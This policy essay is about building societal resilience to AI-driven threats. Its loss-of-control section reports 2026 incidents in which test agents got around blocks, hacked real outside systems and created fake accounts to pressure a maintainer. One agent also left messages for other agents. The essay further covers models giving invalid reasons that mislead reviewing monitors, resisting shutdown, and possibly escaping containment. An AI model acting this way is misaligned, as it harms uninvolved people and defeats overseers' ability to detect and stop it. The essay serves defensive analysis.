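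Advance warnings, or "prebunking", explain a manipulative technique before people encounter it. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues ran short videos as YouTube adverts. Viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques when tested within a day. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) found that texts and videos could keep working for a month, that the effect of a game faded sooner, and that reminders helped people retain what they had learned. A government that used such warnings would therefore need to repeat them close to polling day.

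Training can also make people distrust true content. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested media-literacy tips, fact-checks and other measures in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that they reduced misperceptions but increased scepticism. How much this matters depends on how many of the stories people normally read are true. Suppose training cuts belief in false stories from 30% to 20% and belief in true ones from 60% to 55%. The trained reader is better at telling them apart, but if 950 of the next 1,000 stories are true, the reader rejects five more false stories and about 48 more true ones. A course should therefore also teach people how to find sources they can trust, and researchers should always test it on true stories as well as false ones.

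Labels that identify AI-generated content have a similar problem. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Labels may do even less against a persuasive argument. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written messages about public policy on about 1,600 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference. A label can still help against a forged video of a candidate, because that deception depends on viewers thinking the recording is real.

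### Too many submissions to read

Even honest submissions can overwhelm an institution. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. Its moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

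That was an increase of 4.4%, while doubling in two years requires growth of about 2.9% a month. One month can't show what would have happened without the cap, since submissions also vary with the academic year. But the cap restricts only people who submit a lot. It has no effect on thousands of newcomers who each submit one AI-assisted paper, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns as the submitter.

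Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before modern AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million, and the New York Attorney General's *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. One college student used software to submit 7.7 million opposing repeal under invented names. The fake comments buried the genuine ones. Investigators could recognise many fakes by their repeated wording, but a language model can now word each one differently.

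Courts have to check the submissions they receive, which takes time even when few are false. In 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The judges held that lawyers must check research done with AI and warned that those who don't could face contempt proceedings. This warning deters careless lawyers without limiting how many people may bring a claim. It works less well for people who represent themselves, who may not know how to check a citation.

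### Limits that shut people out

More submissions can also be a good sign. If AI helps people claim benefits they were always entitled to, the benefits office is reaching more of the people it exists to serve, and a cap on submissions would save money by denying them those benefits.

Suppose that 10,000 people send one comment each to a consultation and ten campaigns send 5,000 each, for a total of 60,000. A limit of two comments per sender cuts the total to 10,020 while still letting everyone comment. But the campaigns can evade the limit by inventing names, as the student did in 2017, so it needs an identity check. If 3% of the 10,000 people have no accepted identity document, the check excludes 300 of them unless they can comment another way, for example at a library or by post.

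Waiting can also do more harm to a benefits applicant than to a scientist. A scientist with a third paper can post it next month and can usually send it to a journal in the meantime, but someone whose benefits application has to wait a month may be unable to pay the rent. A limit on benefits claims would need an exception for urgent cases and a quick appeal to a person, and even then it would be hard to justify.

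Institutions also differ in what they must do with each submission. Officials running a consultation need to understand the arguments, so software can group thousands of similar comments and let staff read examples from each group, but a benefits office has to decide every claim. If it can decide 1,000 a week and receives 1,100, it will have 5,200 waiting after a year, and a new claimant will wait more than five weeks. Software can check forms for missing information, but if the extra claims are genuine, the office needs enough staff to decide another 100 a week, and more to clear the backlog.

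## Preparing for AI systems that escape human control

People seeking money ran all the scams and extortion campaigns described so far, and the police could in principle arrest them. When an AI system escapes human control, there may be no such person. The system itself takes the harmful steps, perhaps because they help it finish a task that someone gave it, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. It can respond to countermeasures, for instance by looking for another way in when an administrator blocks one. Many copies of a model can also run at once, so the same bad behaviour can appear in thousands of places in one day.

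Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human oversight and nobody can readily stop them. During 2026, AI agents repeatedly attacked or entered the computers of outsiders who had nothing to do with the agents' work. Loss of control isn't known to have happened on a scale that endangered a country.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 the UK's AISI gave AI agents a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and traced 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts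 to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and some of them found the messages and used what it had left behind.

AISI knows of no real-world harm from the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behavior in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, such as office work, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet, and the exercise was almost impossible to complete honestly.

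The design of the test doesn't explain everything, though. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

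Other incidents began inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four, and Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) describes several at OpenAI.

| Whose agents | What happened | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, in four cyber security tests | Entered outsiders' systems after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet | Anthropic described three cases on 30 July and the fourth, which dated from January, on 9 September |
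| OpenAI's, in June | Entered Australian government websites | OpenAI notified the Medicare agency on 10 September |
| OpenAI's, in July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face made it public, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, tested by AISI in July | Acted against people and organisations outside the test | AISI noticed on 28 July and published a report on 4 August |

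In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking up statistics for an internal evaluation and kept running into blocks. According to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026), the agent got around the blocks, opened non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

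In all these cases people could still switch the agents off, so none was a loss of control in the full sense. But a test inside an AI company affected a public health agency that had no part in it and no say in how the company ran it. This is a reason to protect the agency as well as regulate the test.

### Finding out in time

OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older activity. It waited until September to notify the government because it wanted to give a full account. The Australian prime minister complained that the notice was an email to a generic government inbox. The agencies seem not to have detected the breaches on their own.

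A government could fix part of this cheaply by setting up one office that takes reports about AI agents at any hour, telling every developer how to reach it, and asking for a preliminary warning within a day or two and a full account later. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Public agencies also need to keep and check their own access records, so that they don't depend on the developer to warn them.

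Anthropic's search for incidents shows that they are hard to detect, even for a company that has all the records. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed another set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Staff found that set only while assembling material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found no other case as severe.

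Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person roughly 85 years of full-time work. Companies therefore have to use AI models as reviewers, and a reviewing model may share the faults of the model it reviews. Järviniemi and colleagues add that monitoring becomes harder when a model gives invalid reasons for what it does, since a reviewer may accept them. The fourth incident came to light because outsiders were about to examine the records, which is a good argument for giving outsiders regular access.

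People can learn from near misses before anyone gets hurt. Competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data for this reason, and American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, with some protection from penalties. AI companies have stronger reasons to keep quiet, since a report may embarrass them in front of customers and regulators. The British government announced in October 2026 that it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, according to the Cabinet Office. It hasn't settled the details, and the threshold for reporting will be one of the harder ones. If every blocked attempt by an AI system to open a web page counts, the office that receives the reports will have too many to handle.

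### Deciding in advance who may act

The Cabinet Office warns that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally handle. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI are working on how to respond to one, and ministers are considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should cover loss of control. Muncaster quotes the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that detection after the fact "will not be enough" without safeguards, live oversight and response plans.

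*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such plans. It distinguishes accidental from adversarial incidents. In an accidental incident, no system is trying to defeat its operators. For example, automated trading agents might react to one another so fast that they drain a market of cash before anyone can intervene. In an adversarial incident, an AI system works to keep people from regaining control.

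Accidents call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic, prepared beforehand and easy to reset. US stock exchanges already have them, and halt trading for 15 minutes when share prices fall 7% in a day. Against an adversary, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each harsher step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The proposal has three levels of severity:

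| Severity | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0: a single data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it |
| 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, dividing national networks into sections | Cutting networks, denying the system computing power, an international response |
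| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production to prevent something worse |

A breaker should also fail safe, meaning that the system disconnects if someone tampers with it. The paper doesn't discuss one drawback, which is that a criminal could stop a port from working by tampering with its breaker. The port therefore needs a way to operate while disconnected.

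Even after an adversarial system is stopped, dormant copies might remain on ordinary devices and start again when the networks come back. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a stage between containment and recovery, in which specialists remove the threat and restart computers in a restricted "safe mode". One proposed tool, still hypothetical, is an AI system that hunts for the escaped one, but it might need to be as unconstrained as its target. Replacing the affected equipment is the surest method, but it is enormously expensive.

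Each step needs a named person with the legal power to order it. If a regulator can shut down a data centre but only a minister can disconnect a network, the minister needs a deputy who can make that decision at any hour. Rehearsals would expose steps that nobody available can authorise. They would also test whether officials can reach one another if they have to shut down the network they normally use.

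The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in an exercise or an emergency. It does not explain how to detect an incident or tell an accident from an adversary, although the choice between the table's columns depends on that. It also gives little detail on how countries would act together, even though a system with copies in several countries could survive a shutdown in one.

### A shutdown that a country can live through

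One of the two kinds of resilience Gruetzemacher proposes keeps an incident from becoming irreversible by protecting the means of containment. Power stations, for instance, would keep a physical off switch that nobody can bypass through a computer, and two people would have to be present to restart a station. Robots would stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment under human control.

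Defenses against an escaped AI system can rely on limits that no amount of intelligence removes. A machine that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about 11 million years to try every possible 128-bit encryption key. An escaped system could still exploit a mistake in the software that uses the key, or persuade an employee to hand the key over. Persuasion is less certain to work than a technical attack and more likely to alert someone, so forcing the system to depend on it is an improvement.

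The other kind of resilience reduces the harm that the shutdown itself would do. Cutting off power or networks for days could interrupt deliveries of food and medicine and stop equipment that keeps patients alive. A leader who expects this harm may wait too long to order the shutdown.

A simple rule shows what preparation changes. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, A the loss that a shutdown would then prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown. Ordering it makes sense when

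**p × A > C**

Suppose a shutdown would cost £100 billion and, if the threat is real, prevent £400 billion of harm. The authorities should then order it only if they are more than 25% sure that the threat is real. If stockpiles, spare generators and offline payments cut the cost to £20 billion, that threshold falls to 5%. Being able to act on weaker evidence could matter a great deal, because an escaped system may spread while officials gather more.

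Acting at 5% also means 19 of every 20 such shutdowns would be false alarms, and people who had lived through several might ignore the next. Some governments already cut off the internet to suppress protests, and a cheaper shutdown would make that easier too. A law that grants this power should therefore limit how long a shutdown can last and require a court or parliament to review it.

Food is probably the best place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gruetzemacher knows of no state that has acted on their work. Estonia's list of essential functions would also be useful, but some of its fallbacks for them would not. For example, a duplicate population register on an ally's servers protects against a cyber attack, but it would not help if the government had deliberately disconnected the networks.

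### Keeping essential services independent of AI

Shutting down AI also does more harm as essential services come to rely on it. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, emphasises that the dependence is mutual. AI needs electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications, and operators increasingly use AI to run the power grid and protect communications. If a grid can't balance supply and demand without AI, switching off the data centres may cause a blackout.

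They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. A faulty AI model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, but one at a water company could cut off the water supply. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. They want governments and companies to build in safeguards now, while so much money is going into new systems, because changing course later could be too expensive. This is plausible, since a manual valve costs less to include in a new pumping station than to add to an old one.

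Manual controls are useless without people who know how to operate them. In the RAND commentary *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that training could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is close. Suppose a water company needs 100 people to run its plants by hand. If 8% leave each year and the company trains nobody, it will have 43 after ten years. Training eight people a year would keep the number at 100, but a company under pressure to cut costs will see little reason to pay for skills it hopes never to use. The government would have to require companies to keep a reserve of trained workers or pay for it, and those workers would need regular rehearsals to maintain their skills.

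All of this would also help in a solar storm, a war or an ordinary software failure. The case for physical off switches on robots depends much more on how likely AI is to escape.

### Whether a capable enough AI would defeat the preparations

Many people who worry most about loss of control think that preparing for it outside AI companies is close to pointless. Gruetzemacher attributes the view that such an incident would be unmanageable to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The argument can be put as follows:

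1. An AI system with almost any aim has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't achieve the aim afterwards.
2. A capable enough system would understand society's defences better than the defenders do, not least because governments publish many of their plans.
3. It would therefore behave well until it could defeat those defences.
4. By the time anyone noticed, no response would work, and people wouldn't get a second attempt.
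5. So only prevention works, and it has to happen at the developer, before the system exists or while it is still contained.

The premises assume AI systems with very different abilities. The first may not need a system much more capable than today's, since researchers have already seen models resist shutdown in experiments. Knowing about published plans takes little more than the ability to read. Behaving well for months in every copy, under constant testing, is much harder, and overpowering every human response is harder still. The agents of 2026 fell far short of this. One advertised its work in public messages. Several incidents went unnoticed for months, but mainly because nobody was looking in the right place.

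One argument for preparing is that many incidents will involve weaker systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even limited systems can be hard to control when companies deploy enough of them or connect them to important decisions. A response office, access records and circuit-breakers would help with such incidents whatever happens later. The same measures might not work against a superintelligence, and an easy success against a weak system might make officials overconfident.

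Another reply is that intelligence doesn't remove physical and institutional barriers. An escaped system needs computers and electricity and, for now, people to build and repair the equipment. Deliveries take weeks, banks delay suspicious payments, and DNA suppliers check their customers. These barriers should slow a system about as capable as a skilled criminal group or an intelligence service. They would be less reliable against a superintelligence, which could persuade people to help or find a route nobody had thought to block. They will also weaken against every kind of system if robots take over construction and repairs.

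Sienicki and Sienicki describe six barriers that must all fail before a catastrophe occurs: alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. They give no probabilities, but as an illustration, if each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all six fail is about 1.6% (0.5⁶). If a single cause defeats all of them, such as an AI system that plans better than everyone who maintains them, the chance stays at 50%. Supporters of preparation in effect assume that the barriers fail for different reasons, while critics assume that superintelligence would defeat them all.

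The remaining argument for preparation is that it would make a shutdown less harmful, so authorities could order one on weaker evidence. This helps most against a system that is too widespread for its developer to switch off but still depends on networks and data centres that people control. Gruetzemacher describes a period just after a highly capable system escapes, before it has set up backups, when it would still be vulnerable. A government that could act on a 5% chance of an escape might shut the system down in that period, while one that needed near certainty would probably act too late. Against a superintelligence, the argument applies only to this early period, and only if someone detects the escape.

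| Reply | Agents like those of 2026 | Systems as able as skilled human teams | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many incidents will involve weaker systems | Applies fully | Applies in part, since such systems could hide some of their copies | Doesn't apply |
| Physical and institutional barriers slow action | Applies fully | Applies while the systems need people and ordinary suppliers | Applies only to barriers based on physical or mathematical limits, if nobody can be persuaded to open them |
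| Authorities can afford a shutdown | Rarely needed | Applies, and is most useful here | Applies only before the system has spread or taken control of infrastructure |

Gruetzemacher also draws the opposite conclusion from the second premise. If an AI system can foresee society's defences, strong defences might deter it from trying to take control. That may be true of a system that weighs its chances carefully, but such a system could also decide to wait until its chances improve. The paper accepts that a system that expected its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

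Most of the objection therefore holds for a superintelligence, and the best chance of preventing harm is inside the company that builds it. The incidents of 2026 also show how much simple precautions there can achieve. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in the research environments involved, and AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default. But nobody will know at the start of an incident how capable the escaped system is. If officials assume the worst and do nothing, they will also fail to stop a system they could have contained by ordering one data centre to be disconnected.

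## Who pays, and whether governments can deliver

A water company that keeps enough workers to run its plants by hand pays all their wages. If officials have to shut down the AI that normally runs the plants, most of the benefit will go to others, such as the households that still have drinking water and the hospital that can stay open. The company therefore has little reason to train as many workers as the town needs. Many other kinds of resilience have the same problem.

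### Why markets buy too little resilience

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks set out tests and conditions for release, but contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha argues that the companies' incentives make this gap predictable. An AI company makes money by releasing models early and selling them widely, while the ability to absorb a shock benefits society as a whole. Companies also prefer vague plans because precise commitments weaken their position with regulators and competitors.

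Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying and one person's use leaves no less for others. Everyone then has a reason to wait for someone else to buy it. For example, 1,000 companies might use a free software library with a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would cost £100,000 and save each company £500. The repair would be worth £500,000 in total, but no company would spend £100,000 to save £500.

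Other kinds of resilience are only partly public. Let B be the total benefit of a measure, C its cost and s the share of the benefit that goes to the buyer. Society gains if B is greater than C, but the buyer gains only if

**s × B > C**

Better logins for a private hospital might cost £40,000 and prevent £100,000 of harm, £30,000 of it to the hospital and the rest to patients and neighbouring hospitals. The hospital would lose £10,000 by buying them, so a grant slightly larger than that should be enough to persuade it. Testing a town's sewage for new diseases might have the same cost and total benefit, but if the town gets only 1% of that benefit, someone else has to pay at least £39,000. Each pound of grant money therefore prevents more harm when spent on hospital logins, but hardly anyone would test sewage without public money.

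Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Mengesha cites a climate change experiment in which players could avoid a catastrophe if together they contributed enough. When the players didn't know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Nobody knows how much preparation for AI is enough either. The comparison is limited because a government can compel people to contribute.

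As a partial remedy, Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what they would do in a given emergency and what resources they would commit. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised. The registry would be cheap compared with a vaccine factory. Mengesha accepts, however, that organisations may file plans they can't carry out, and that prevention is still the better investment against threats to human survival.

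### Five ways to pay

In environmental policy, the "polluter pays" principle holds that whoever creates a risk should pay for it. The main ways of funding resilience to AI threats follow this principle to different degrees:

| Source of money | Who pays | Fit with the principle | When the money arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Taxpayers | Poor, except for dangers that exist without AI | Before harm |
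| Levy on AI developers | Developers, and their customers through higher prices | Fairly good, but careful and careless developers may pay the same | Before harm |
| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Good if the victim can prove what caused the loss | After harm |
| Insurance | Whoever buys the policy | Good if developers must buy it, poor if victims do | After harm |
| Company donations | Companies that volunteer | Weak, because the donor chooses the amount | When the donor chooses |

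It is often hard to say who created the risk. In a ransomware attack, the criminal is most to blame, but the police rarely recover the money. The AI developer, the company that sold insecure software and the hospital that reused a password may also have contributed.

AI also causes only part of the danger. If ransomware would cost a country £100 million a year without AI and costs £150 million with it, AI accounts for a third of the loss, so charging AI developers for the entire defence would be unfair. This is in tension with the no-regret argument, because the more useful a defence would be without AI, the weaker the case for making AI companies pay for it. General taxation suits hospital backups and preparations for natural pandemics. A levy is easier to justify for an office that responds to escaped AI agents, because nobody would need that office without AI.

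Britain already has a levy of roughly the right size. Since the 2022–23 financial year, banks and other businesses covered by money-laundering rules have paid an economic crime levy, which rises with their revenue and was meant to raise about £100 million a year. If AI developers had £10 billion of sales in Britain, a 1% levy would raise the same amount. But a developer that gives away an open-weight model may have no British sales to tax. A levy based on revenue also would not reward companies for better safeguards, and one based on risk would require the government to measure how dangerous each model is.

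Liability rewards care, but only up to the amount a company can pay. Suppose a company has £10 billion in assets and a model with a 1% chance each year of causing £100 billion of damage. The expected damage is £1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is £100 million a year. It would save money by refusing a £200 million safeguard that removed the danger. Liability also gives hospitals no money to prepare. According to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), British ministers will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, but that consultation is about insecure technology in general.

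Insurers can encourage preparation by charging less to customers who take precautions, but one software flaw can affect thousands of customers at once. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 2% yearly chance of losing £5 million, the insurer expects to pay an average of £100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will rarely receive more than 35 claims in a year. But if one shared flaw causes them all, it will pay nothing in most years and £5 billion about once every 50 years.

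Governments can take on the largest losses. After IRA bombings in London made insurers unwilling to cover terrorism, the British government helped set up Pool Re in 1993, a shared fund that the Treasury promised to support if it ran out of money. A similar fund could cover large AI-assisted attacks, though taxpayers would pay for the worst ones.

### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury announced four spending lines worth £415 million in total for security against AI threats. The Budget four days later included two more, as Koopman reported.

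| Spending line | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A new laboratory (£100 million), disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65 million) |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for flaws in infrastructure and the wider economy |
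| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million fund for British companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit (added in the Budget) | £40 million | Detecting AI systems that act outside their controls, and responding to incidents |
| Cyber security for public services (added in the Budget) | £24 million | Hospitals, schools and local authorities |

The institute mainly tests developers' models, which helps defenders only if someone uses the results to prepare. Without the institute, the original package comes to £295 million. The two additions raise the total to £359 million, or £479 million with the institute.

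Neither the Treasury's descriptions of the four original lines nor Koopman's account of the Budget gives the number of years the money covers. If the £359 million has to last three years, it comes to about £120 million a year, or £1.70 for each person in the country, compared with about £5 per person if the government spends it all in one year.

The government had already made commitments of similar size. In the 2025 spending review it pledged £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In January 2026 it announced £210 million to secure its own digital services, according to Tech.eu's *UK bets £210M on cybersecurity to unlock digital government* (2026). That is more than the £154 million in the October package for the vulnerability centre, the Cyber Shield and public services combined. The October funding therefore adds to existing budgets and understates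 Britain's total spending on resilience.

Britain could probably afford to spend more on resilience. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) rejects broad tax rises and puts debt interest at an average of £14 billion a year above the spring forecast. It still leaves a £15 billion margin under the government's "stability rule" in 2029–30. Spending of £120 million a year is less than 1% of that margin.

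The same Budget also cuts departments' capital budgets by a further 1% from 2027–28 to 2029–30 to help fund defence, on top of an earlier 1% cut (Coe, 2026, *The Budget*). The new cut raises £3 billion, more than eight times the £359 million. Capital budgets pay for buildings, equipment and research, so a hospital could receive a grant to secure its network but lose the money to replace a scanner that runs on outdated software. Departments may protect such purchases, and many people would call defence a form of resilience, but the combined effect on hospitals and councils could easily be negative.

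The package also spends more on finding flaws than on helping public services fix them. The centre that looks for flaws gets nearly three times the £24 million that hospitals, schools and councils get for security. Yet the backlog of open-source repairs and the government's own pilots showed that finding flaws is now easier than fixing them. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, reports a minister's statement that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in some public bodies' systems. England alone has about 22,000 state schools. If they received the whole £24 million, each would get about £1,100, and hospitals and councils would get nothing.

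Some of the cyber money also supports British industry. The £25 million fund may produce useful tools, but a council that can't install its current updates won't benefit much from a new product. Stan notes that the Treasury didn't say when the tools from the Cyber Shield and the centre will be in use, or how much they will do without a person's approval.

### What AI companies contribute

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million, twice as much as the government is giving it. According to the Cabinet Office, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

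Credits are less useful than cash because the laboratory can't use them to pay a virologist or buy a freezer. If every £1 of AI use requires £1 of staff and equipment, the government's £100 million is enough to use only half of the £200 million in credits. The credits may also cost the donors less than their face value. If running a model costs a company 40p for every £1 it charges, £200 million of credits costs £80 million.

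The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes to attract philanthropic money as well, which could reduce the laboratory's dependence on two suppliers. The AI Security Institute tests the same companies' models, so it matters that its new £120 million comes from the government. Ministers may still find it awkward to publicise a bad test result for a company that has just given £100 million to another of their projects.

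The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has pledged a much larger sum. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation committed $25 billion, shared between health research and "AI resilience". For resilience, it promised to support technical solutions, which it compared to the security industry that grew up to protect hospitals, banks and power grids from cyberattacks.

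The announcement didn't divide the $25 billion between the two purposes or set a timetable, so it can't all be counted as resilience spending. If a tenth went to resilience over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, still more than Britain's £120 million. The foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI shares, and a disaster caused by an OpenAI model could sharply reduce their value just when people needed the money.

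### The United States and Australia

The US government spends far more on cyber defence than Britain's package provides, but in 2025 it began cutting back. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, by almost $500 million to about $2.4 billion, and removing around 1,000 posts. The House appropriations committee proposed a cut of only about $135 million. Many employees left before the budget was settled, and CISA shrank from about 3,400 people at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end. In September 2025 CISA also stopped funding the main centre through which state and local governments share warnings about cyber attacks, and the centre now charges them for membership.

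In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Two of the main Covid-19 vaccines use mRNA, which makes new vaccines quick to design. The department argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and said it would support other types. Many vaccine researchers objected, partly because speed matters in an outbreak. The projects were worth more than Britain's original package, excluding the institute, at 2025 exchange rates.

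The administration has since given its agencies more to do. CISA, which had lost nearly 30% of its staff in a year, has to help set up the clearinghouse for software flaws that the president ordered in June 2026. The new policy on DNA screening relies on work that NIST may not have the money to do. The United States still starts from a much higher level of spending than most countries. But new duties add little to resilience if agencies lack the staff to carry them out, and the staff who left took years of experience that the agencies can't quickly replace.

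Australia has funded resilience without presenting most of it as AI policy. Its 2023 cyber security strategy provided A$586.9 million in new money for a programme that runs to 2030. It opened a permanent Centre for Disease Control in January 2026, with A$251.7 million over four years. Its AI Safety Institute received A$29.9 million. Australia therefore committed 28 times as much to the two defensive programmes as to the institute, while the ratio in Britain's package is three to one. The periods differ, and the Australian programmes also cover threats unrelated to AI, so the comparison mainly shows how much the ratio depends on which programmes people count. The money also didn't guarantee competence, since the government seems to have learned that an agent had entered its Medicare portal only when OpenAI emailed it.

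### Whether weak governments can do this

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan think weak state capacity helps explain why people want drastic action against AI developers. A government that has failed for years to get hospitals to update their computers can still pass a law about half a dozen companies, because such a law is quick to write and has obvious targets. They consider this a bad reason to choose it, and would rather governments became better at protecting people.

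Their explanation can also be used to argue against their own proposal. Resilience requires thousands of hospitals, councils and utilities to do competent work over many years. If governments can't manage that, the countries most tempted to regulate developers are also the least able to build resilience. A sceptic could conclude that these countries should regulate developers because they are able to do so.

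Developer regulation also takes skill, however. A regulator has to employ people who can tell whether a company's tests are any good, and who could earn much more at that company. It needs fewer of them, though. Twenty specialists for each of six developers makes 120 people, while one technician for each of 1,000 hospitals makes 1,000. So the objection is strong against programmes that depend on many separate organisations, but weaker against other kinds of resilience:

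| Measure | Who has to act | What the government has to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying fraud victims | Banks and other payment firms | Write the rule and check that firms follow it |
| Screening DNA orders | A limited number of suppliers | Set standards and test suppliers |
| Repairing open-source software | The maintainers of important projects | Choose the projects and fund them for years |
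| Securing hospitals, schools and councils | Tens of thousands of organisations | Provide money, find staff and check the work |
| Cleaning the air in classrooms | Tens of thousands of schools | Buy equipment and keep it running |

A government with limited capacity should start near the top of the table. The British repayment rule gave banks a financial reason to work out how to detect fraud, so officials didn't have to tell each bank how to do it.

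Resilience also has the advantage that a partly completed programme still helps. If a government plans to secure 1,000 hospitals and reaches only 400, those 400 are safer. By contrast, a rule meant to keep a capability from criminals achieves little if five of six developers obey it and the sixth publishes its model's weights, because criminals can use that model. But a rule against careless testing would still reduce the danger of an AI system escaping at each of the five companies that obey.

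Kapoor and Narayanan can also reply that governments can build capacity, and that a hospital with good technicians benefits whatever happens with AI. This is true over a decade but less persuasive for the next two years, and voters give politicians little reason to begin. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet they estimated that $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A minister who prevents an attack on a hospital similarly has nothing visible to show voters. Legal duties and funding commitments that last longer than one government would help, though they also make it harder to stop a programme that doesn't work.

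### How anyone would know the money worked

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues concludes that efforts to build resilience are uneven and mostly untested. The amount of money spent and the number of flaws found aren't enough to show whether people are safer. One response is to measure a country's preparedness indirectly through indicators, which are figures that are easier to observe.

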